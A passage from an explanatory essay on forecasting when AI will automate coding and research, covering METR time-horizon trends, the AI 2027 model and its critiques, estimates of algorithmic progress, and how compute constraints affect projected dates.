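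GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and the 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. METR trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to suit AI raises every model's score together. Growth since 2024 looked faster, with a doubling time of 143 days, but that estimate came from only a few models.

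Time horizons are based on how long tasks take a capable newcomer. When METR asked outside contractors to fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the code.

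The tasks are also less messy than most jobs. Software can score all of them, a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and none involve working with other people or AI agents. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others.

Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI can quickly do some things that would take people extremely long, yet struggles with simple spatial reasoning. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon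 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model will seem to improve unusually fast while its horizon is in the easier range.

### From a horizon to a date

METR chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as its target. New employees begin to justify their pay after about that long, and an AI with that horizon might be able to learn how a company works as they do. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that would take 3.7 years and produce a one-month horizon near the end of 2028. METR's central estimate was later, in mid-2029, because o3 was above the long-run trend line. Its 80% interval was only about two years wide, but it left out possible changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, which METR considered the main uncertainties.

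The target horizon is a judgement, much like Cotra's training requirement. In *Timelines Forecast*, published with *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic (2025) estimated the 80% horizon that would indicate that AI could do all the coding at a leading company. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, because he thought METR's tasks were much easier than a company's own projects. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

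They also had to decide whether each doubling would take as long as the one before. The table shows the results from their starting point, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, without any speedup of research by AI.

| Growth of the 80% horizon | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | early 2031 | late 2034 |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | end of 2028 | spring 2031 |
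| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | summer 2027 | spring 2028 |

With a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, the two targets are reached more than two years apart. If doublings get faster, the gap shrinks to about eight months, so the choice of target matters little to a forecaster who expects acceleration.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a fictional company develops a *superhuman coder* in March 2027. This AI can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5% of its computers. This is a stricter definition than that of the Automated Coder.

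The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's trend to the target horizon, then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would get faster even without AI's help, 45% that they would stay the same and 10% that they would slow down. The simulation also includes AI speeding up AI research.

Their preferred method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, and estimates when AI will match the best human on it. It then adds the time needed, at the 2024 pace of progress, to close the remaining gaps, such as handling huge codebases or working without automatic tests. The median gaps sum to about 42 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Progress speeds up along the way, so the calendar time is shorter.

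| Median for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench and remaining gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Kokotajlo's overall median was 2028. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's medians as January 2032 from the model and November 2033 overall. FutureSearch's forecasters gave later dates partly because they doubted that AI would cope without constant feedback. They expected AI to need 18 months to overcome this, compared with Lifland's estimate of six months and Jurkovic's of three. On RE-Bench, AI agents had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs about three times.

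### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast's reasoning and code. Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Late in the year, they published a long reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, even an endless series of doublings takes a limited time:

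4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in March 2025 would reach an infinite horizon at the same time as one that could manage 15-minute tasks.

The authors replied that the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who starts the curve at a much lower horizon should also start with a longer doubling time. That answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends mostly on the initial doubling time and the 10% reduction, and the authors had little evidence for the 10%. Lifland later tested his intuitions about how much harder it is to extend a horizon at different lengths. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, and comparing weeks with years implied 30% less. The horizon becomes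 infinite after 64 months if the reduction is 7% instead of 10%.

The authors had a theoretical reason to expect acceleration, which Kwa and colleagues had also given. If an AI can complete at least 80% of tasks of any length that human experts can do, its 80% horizon is infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the trend must steepen before such an AI exists. Lifland added that long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns them for one long task should be able to use them on others. But the infinite-horizon argument doesn't establish when the steepening begins. It could begin at horizons of a few hours or only shortly before AGI, and the authors agreed that METR's data could not yet settle this.

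titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had slowed research down before 2025. This led to a bug. The model assumed that AI already made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between the two, the code produced a factor of 3.06, the geometric mean. Lifland had intended to average only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives 1.87. Correcting the bug moved the median about nine months later.

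The bug fix was one of several corrections. In May, Lifland had already moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, after comments by another critic, Peter Johnson. Most of that shift came from better accounting for how research gets harder. The bug fix then moved the median to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%, so the scenario remained possible on the authors' assumptions but became much less likely.

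titotal thought people should not make life decisions on the basis of a model with so little theory or data behind it. The authors answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who enrols in law school is implicitly betting that AI will not make the degree worthless soon. This is a good argument for making forecasts, but it doesn't give a reader much reason to prefer 2027 to 2035. titotal had shown that several very different curves fit METR's few points, and the authors agreed.

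### Why dates moved later

Lifland's median forecast for when AI would beat experts at nearly all mental work was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. His reasons for the change included the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

GPT-5 came out in August and disappointed people who had expected a leap. METR measured its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong gives a 95% interval of one to four and a half hours. The result fitted the trend and made much faster progress less likely.

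In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt explained how his forecast had changed. At the start of the year, he had thought horizons might reach eight hours by the summer, because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Horizons did grow faster than in 2024, doubling every 135 days instead of every 185, but without a large jump. He suspected that o3 had provided a one-time boost and expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

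He wanted to know when AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks, because he thought automation might then begin to speed up AI research substantially. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 25 minutes. A month of work is 400 times as long, or 8.6 doublings, which would take four years at 170 days per doubling. To get there by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. After the month-long milestone, he expected about two more years before AI could do all the engineering in AI research, and another three to eighteen months before it could do all of the research. Adding these up puts full automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033.

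| Full automation of AI research by | Greenblatt, early 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Greenblatt's probability for the near date fell by two fifths, while his probability for the later date barely changed. A year of steady growth was evidence against both a sudden jump and the idea that AI had stopped improving soon after GPT-4. A reader wondered whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. That is a fair doubt about GPT-5, whose training run was a smaller step up than those of earlier generations, but it matters less for his forecast, which relied on all the companies' releases that year.

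Later models matched or exceeded the trend. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, and AIgazine's *AI models now handle 5-hour software tasks autonomously* reports 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. The uncertainty intervals were wide, from under 2 hours to over 20 for Opus 4.5, partly because METR had few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

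Agents remained unreliable even as their time horizons grew. An agent that succeeds at 80% of 25-minute tasks will complete a chain of ten such tasks 11% of the time, if failures are independent and any one failure ruins the result. Employers who need nearly every job done correctly may have to wait years for suitable agents after the 50% horizon reaches the length of their projects. METR had too few tasks to measure horizons at 95% reliability.

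Forecasters also worried that AI's gains on measured tasks might not carry over to real work. Reinforcement learning works best when software can mark the answer, as it can for mathematics, much of coding and METR's tasks. Lifland had written in April that progress on such tasks kept surprising him, but that the effects on real work were smaller than he would have expected. He thought AI might keep improving through trial and error without learning to handle vague assignments. If so, the gap between the measured horizon and what AI can do in an office would keep growing. However, Kwa and colleagues had found equally fast improvement on their messier tasks, though these were also marked automatically.

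Kokotajlo thought the recent pace might not last. Reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute, so companies could increase it very quickly, but once it accounts for most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. He therefore leaned towards expecting horizons to return to their older, slower trend, although he still thought the faster growth might be the start of the predicted acceleration.

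### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

At the end of December, the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* calculation with a new model. It still starts from METR's trend, but it ties the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. Both grow more slowly if companies run short of money, chips or researchers, and faster if AI speeds up research. The Automated Coder arrives when the horizon reaches a target the user chooses.

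The model then tracks *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. AI that codes perfectly but has poor taste will waste much of a company's limited compute on uninformative experiments. Once AI matches the best human researchers at this too, people are no longer needed for AI research, and the model then simulates how quickly AI improves itself.

With Lifland's median settings, the old model's accelerating version had put a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. The group broke down the difference of five years:

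| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| Compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Software progress also requires compute for experiments | about 1 year |
| Other settings, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |

Only about seven months of this came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland expected. The group said its improvements to the model mattered more than new evidence.

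The two-year item comes partly from diminishing returns. In the April model, AI that doubled the pace of software research would keep software improving twice as fast indefinitely. Davidson instead assumed that each doubling of cumulative research brings the same improvement. Under that assumption, if research effort is growing steadily and AI permanently doubles it, cumulative research eventually reaches twice what it would have been. This adds the improvement from one doubling, and the pace then gradually returns to what it was. Progress stays fast only if AI keeps increasing its boost to research.

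The shape of the horizon curve was still a matter of judgement. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching from accelerating to steady doublings delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With steady doublings at the recent pace of about four months, the forecast was 2030. His overall distribution gave a 9% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. The group moved its dates earlier again during 2026.

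Kokotajlo was nervous about relying so heavily on METR. Longer tasks cost more to build and to test on people, and he feared METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027, just when a sharp upturn might appear. He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, but nobody had measured it regularly enough to show a trend.

### The case for waiting decades

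Ege Erdil, who had earlier worked on the evolution anchor, thought even the revised dates were far too early. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median date for automating all remote work about 20 years away and gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060.

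He preferred to extrapolate revenue, because no benchmark measures whether AI can do a whole remote job. People who could work from home earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at its average rate, it would reach that sum in seven or eight years. The AI Futures Project got a similar estimate from AI companies' revenue, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether such growth can continue.

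Erdil expected AI revenue growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Nvidia's annualized revenue had also been rising by about $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth rate was falling.

For example, suppose revenue has to double seven more times and the next doubling takes a year. All seven doublings take 7 years if the growth rate stays constant. They take 127 years if revenue rises by the same amount each year, because each doubling then takes twice as long as the last. On Erdil's preferred curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% at each doubling, and the seven doublings take 26 years.

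The early dates could still prove right if AI research sped up, but Erdil doubted that software alone would make this happen. Besides ideas, researchers need real-world data and compute for experiments. Many of the best algorithms also work only at large scale, so a company that stopped adding chips might soon run out of improvements. He gave about a 10% chance that, within the decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computers no more than doubled. He called his arguments on this point "not very strong", since nobody knew how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of compute.

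Erdil's other argument also uses the brain, this time to estimate the compute needed to run AI. He observed that computers' advantage over people shrinks as tasks get more like ordinary work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. He therefore guessed that AI would at first need about as much compute as the brains it replaced, whereas people tend to assume that AI will do any job far more cheaply than a person once it can do it at all.

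By Carlsmith's estimate, the world's eight billion brains do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could do about 4 × 10²¹, roughly 1/2,000 as much. Erdil calculated that if chip prices keep falling at the usual rate, $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ FLOP per second in about 20 years, more than all human brains combined.

Like Cotra's anchors, this assumes that AI and brains need similar amounts of computation for the same work. As evidence, Erdil cited AI revenue of only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, which was close to world output per person and had not risen since ChatGPT despite much better models. But competition can keep prices low while the work becomes more valuable, so revenue per chip may understate the value of AI's work.

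Erdil's forecast is also for a much broader event than the coding milestones. He and Lifland disagree about how soon that event would follow the milestones, because Lifland expects automated research to bring the rest quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly contrasts Lifland with Mechanize, which Erdil co-founded. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise very fast and still forecast a late date if they think the benchmarks measure only a small part of the work.

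## 2025 and 2026: how much of the progress training compute explains

Most of the recalculated forecasts estimate when effective compute will reach the training requirement. This method works only if researchers can measure the two factors of effective compute, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and if each can grow without the other. By late 2026 there were good reasons to doubt both conditions. Anthropic had also disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some of the most capable, took less compute to train than Grok 4 had in 2025.

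### A common scale for ability

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers need a way to tell when two models are equally capable. A single benchmark rarely helps for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method, item response theory, gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty:

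**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))**

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results. This puts two models on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests.

According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores on an early version of the index rose each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice as fast as before then.

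This is hard to explain with effective compute. Suppose effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, fivefold from compute and threefold from algorithms. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as the AI Futures Project assumes, then for the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 15 × 15 = 225-fold a year. With training compute still growing fivefold, algorithms would have to improve 45-fold a year. Either algorithmic progress became much faster in 2024, or the same increase in effective compute now adds more points than it used to, and the scores alone can't show which.

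nostalgebraist, who had criticised the 2020 report for depending on continued hardware progress, looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Many people credited AI coding agents for the later speedup, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. In that case each company gained once from the same invention, and the two accelerations are not a sign that a third is coming.

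### Estimating algorithmic progress

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from lists of existing models, using each model's training compute, release date and ability. Epoch AI, in a review of the evidence, describes two methods. One picks a level of ability and tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. The other fits an equation to all the models at once. In its simplest form, the equation is

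**ability = a × log₁₀(training compute) + b × years + constant,**

and algorithms improve by a factor of 10^(b/a) a year.

How much of the progress compute explains depends heavily on *a*, the number of points that ten times more compute adds. In a made-up example, the best models gain 15 points a year while training compute grows fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If *a* is 15, compute explains 10.5 of the points and better methods explain 4.5, so algorithms improve twofold a year. If *a* is 7.5, better methods explain 9.75 points and algorithms improve 20-fold a year. Compute has grown while methods have improved for years, so their effects are hard to separate.

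Ho and colleagues (2024) studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their 2025 paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the ECI, and its results include some of the gains from later training. Aaron Scher used the first method, and the Epoch AI review includes its author's own guess.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Interval |
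|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's review | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The last two are 80% intervals and the others 95%. Even these may be too narrow. Parker Whitfill, an economist, objected that the 2025 equation assumes every company has equally good methods at any one time, and that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. Companies can differ a lot. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were a month of algorithmic progress, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

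MIRI's estimate of up to 60-fold a year applies to matching a level of ability that other models have already reached. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. But a developer trying to reach a level first has no larger model to copy, so the catch-up rate is more useful for estimating how soon other companies could reproduce TAI than when the first one could train it.

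### Gains that grow with scale

Between 2012 and 2023, algorithms supposedly became about 22,000 times as efficient. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) switched individual innovations on and off in small models to find the source of this gain, but could account for less than a tenfold improvement.

Most of the rest depends on how much compute a developer uses. Epoch AI gives the figures for LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. To match a modern transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needs 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needs 26 times as much, and extending the fitted lines to 10²³ FLOP gives more than 20,000 times. The advantage grows roughly 2.7-fold whenever compute grows tenfold, so

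**efficiency gain ∝ compute^0.43.**

Almost all the scale-dependent gain from better algorithms comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's new balance between parameters and training text. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this gain doubles every year (5^0.43 ≈ 2) without any new inventions. Researchers who measure it see steady algorithmic progress because developers are using old inventions at a larger scale.

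A model that multiplies compute and algorithms as separate factors therefore goes wrong when compute growth slows, because it keeps algorithms improving at the old rate when much of that improvement would stop too. For example, in the recalculation of Cotra's long-horizon anchor, physical compute is flat from 2030 but algorithms still improve threefold a year, and developers reach the anchor's median in 2038. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from 2026, puts the improvement in learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla, at less than tenfold, or about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate after 2030, the date moves to the early 2060s.

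The base year also matters, because Cotra stated her compute requirements for 2020 algorithms, and developers were already using transformers by then. The gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers therefore doesn't count as progress toward those requirements.

The same factor can also be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and usage falls to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring usage back to 60%. They may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but a compute estimate that assumes 60% usage of the new chips already includes it.

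Gundlach and colleagues' result is still uncertain. They trained no model with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and the relationship might change over that range. They also did not test the contribution of better data or later training.

### Better data

Tenfold progress a year would mean that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, used its compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2 did. The two models' designs are not different enough to make that plausible. Better training data could explain some of the gap, and Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

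For each year from 2019 to 2025, researchers took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and switching recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined reduction was 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The two gains were mostly independent, so better text helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

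OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched it on a set of benchmarks for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of about 6 of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 over seven years works out to about 1.9x a year, the same rate that researchers found for language models held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Small models have therefore improved more slowly than most estimates in the table imply, and not much faster than the image classifiers behind Cotra's forecast.

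Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to the largest models. A small network has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large one can learn from text of much lower quality. Many innovations in model design also stopped huge training runs from breaking down, which let developers use far more compute, and Patel and Han think this mattered more than the compute that better designs saved. This is another way the two factors depend on each other.

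It is also unclear whether gains from better data can continue. Filtering can improve a fixed supply of human text only by a limited amount, and Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can extend that supply. But data selection is also a kind of research that AI might automate early, because a program can train a small model on each candidate dataset and compare the results.

### Reasoning models and pretraining loss

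Reasoning models changed how developers divide compute between training and answering questions. A company pays for training once, but pays for a model's longer reasoning every time somebody asks a question. Cotra's training requirement doesn't include this second cost, but in Davidson's model developers could trade training compute against the compute used to run a model.

Pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 show that pretraining contributed little to these models' gains. OpenAI's chief scientist published its losses that November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table uses values from a Chinese account of the exchange, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's own version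 of the ECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks and is not comparable with Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

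The two companies measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. From GPT-4o to o3, loss hardly changed while the index rose 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than o3 but was less capable. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other later training.

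The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster but the ECI did not accelerate nearly as much. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that the sudden fall happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once, with plenty of spare compute. This fits what OpenAI's president said about the first model after the break. If gw is right, 2026 was partly a correction for earlier stagnation, and extending the new slope would overstate future progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet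 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers about why the ECI didn't show a matching change. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer.

Estimates of effective compute depend heavily on how ability is measured. Measured by pretraining loss, OpenAI made little progress for almost three years and then a great deal in one year, whereas on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), progress sped up in 2024 and then stayed fairly steady. This discrepancy is also a difficulty for the Direct Approach, which derives the training compute requirement from loss. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

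Reasoning models undermine some uses of the 2020 framework but not others. Alexander thought they were too small a change to matter, and one estimate supports him: on two sets of science and mathematics questions, the first reasoning models saved about as much training compute as a tenfold gain in efficiency would. A forecaster can account for this by adding one order of magnitude. But Alexander's critic was right that total training compute no longer shows which of two models is more capable. A forecaster who knew only the training compute of GPT-4.5 and o3 would probably have ranked them in the wrong order.

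### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in ability in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some took considerably less. These totals include reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same and added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

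Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions that used more compute. He suggested about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5, which is still less than Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶.

Cotra's lowest anchor had a median of 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a hundred times more than 10²⁶. How the two compare depends on how much algorithms improved between 2020 and 2026, and estimates of that improvement vary widely.

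| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain in six years | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms | Anchors with a median within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (small models) | about 45 | 4 × 10²⁷ | None |
| 3-fold | 730 | 7 × 10²⁸ | Lifetime |
| 6-fold | 47,000 | 5 × 10³⁰ | Lifetime |
| 10-fold | 1 million | 10³² | Lifetime, short horizon |
| 60-fold (catching up) | 47 billion | 5 × 10³⁶ | Lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

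The 2026 models have not transformed the economy. This is evidence against the short-horizon anchor if algorithms improved tenfold a year. It is little evidence against the anchor if they improved only threefold a year, because a training run as large as those behind the 2026 models would still fall short of the anchor's median by a factor of more than 100.

No experiment could show which row is right, because there may be no amount of compute that would let 2020 methods match a 2026 model, a problem Yudkowsky raised in 2021. The bottom row is the least believable, since much of the catch-up rate comes from copying larger models.

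Kaplan's figures also undermine Cotra's assumption that the cost of the largest training run is the constraint on developers. At the price she expected for 2025, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $250 million, or about $25 million after her 2022 correction. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in one quarter of 2026. It could have afforded a far larger run than most of its models needed, but evidently judged that the rest of the money was better spent on other uses of compute.

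Those uses include experiments, writing synthetic training data and serving customers. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true if companies use compute mainly to discover better methods. That makes the total research budget more informative for forecasts than the size of one run.

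### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built that idea into a forecast. They assumed that METR's time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve only because companies run experiments. When experimental compute grows faster, so does algorithmic efficiency. With their estimates for OpenAI, the relationship is roughly

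**growth of horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experimental compute),**

where each growth rate is the logarithm of the yearly factor. If both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 4^0.89 ≈ 3.4 and doubles about every seven months, as METR observed. If both only double each year, a doubling of the horizon takes nearly 14 months.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used the same methods for every size. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off slightly at the top of that range. They considered this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

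They then used OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those plans, an AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years instead of four. Harder milestones are delayed more because they need more doublings, and the extra doublings all fall in the slow period.

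The formula treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so under it even a vast number of AI systems doing research could not speed that progress up. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until AI begins to accelerate its own development. When they added human researchers as an input, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster.

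Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress by late 2026 without hitting a compute shortage. That counts against the strictest version of the assumption. A shortage could still appear later, and he adds that if algorithmic progress depends on scale, it might slow sharply without larger training runs.

Anthropic's disclosure allows another test of the formula. If training runs stop growing while experimental compute still grows fourfold a year, the formula implies that the horizon doubles only every 14 months. Anthropic's best released models showed no sign of a slowdown on its index. They gained about 22 points a year between February 2025 and June 2026, and improved at about the same rate from June to November 2026. The test is weak, because Anthropic hasn't published the size of its earlier runs and its largest models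 may have kept growing.

Growth in compute will still probably slow. If a company's research compute grew only as fast as sales of AI chips, about 2.5-fold a year, the formula implies that the horizon would double every ten months instead of every seven. One company can outgrow the market for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, but all companies cannot do so at once. OpenAI's plans suggest that money will become a limit around 2028, after several years in which its budget grew much faster than the economy that funds it.

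Companies may also slow down on purpose. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov expects that run to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of what he had expected for a frontier model in 2027.

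## 2026: coding agents, earlier dates and the remaining case for later ones

The move to later dates in 2025 lasted only a few months. That October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. In December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Between those two statements, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and programmers found they could leave it to work through a sizeable project in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write, run and correct code by itself.

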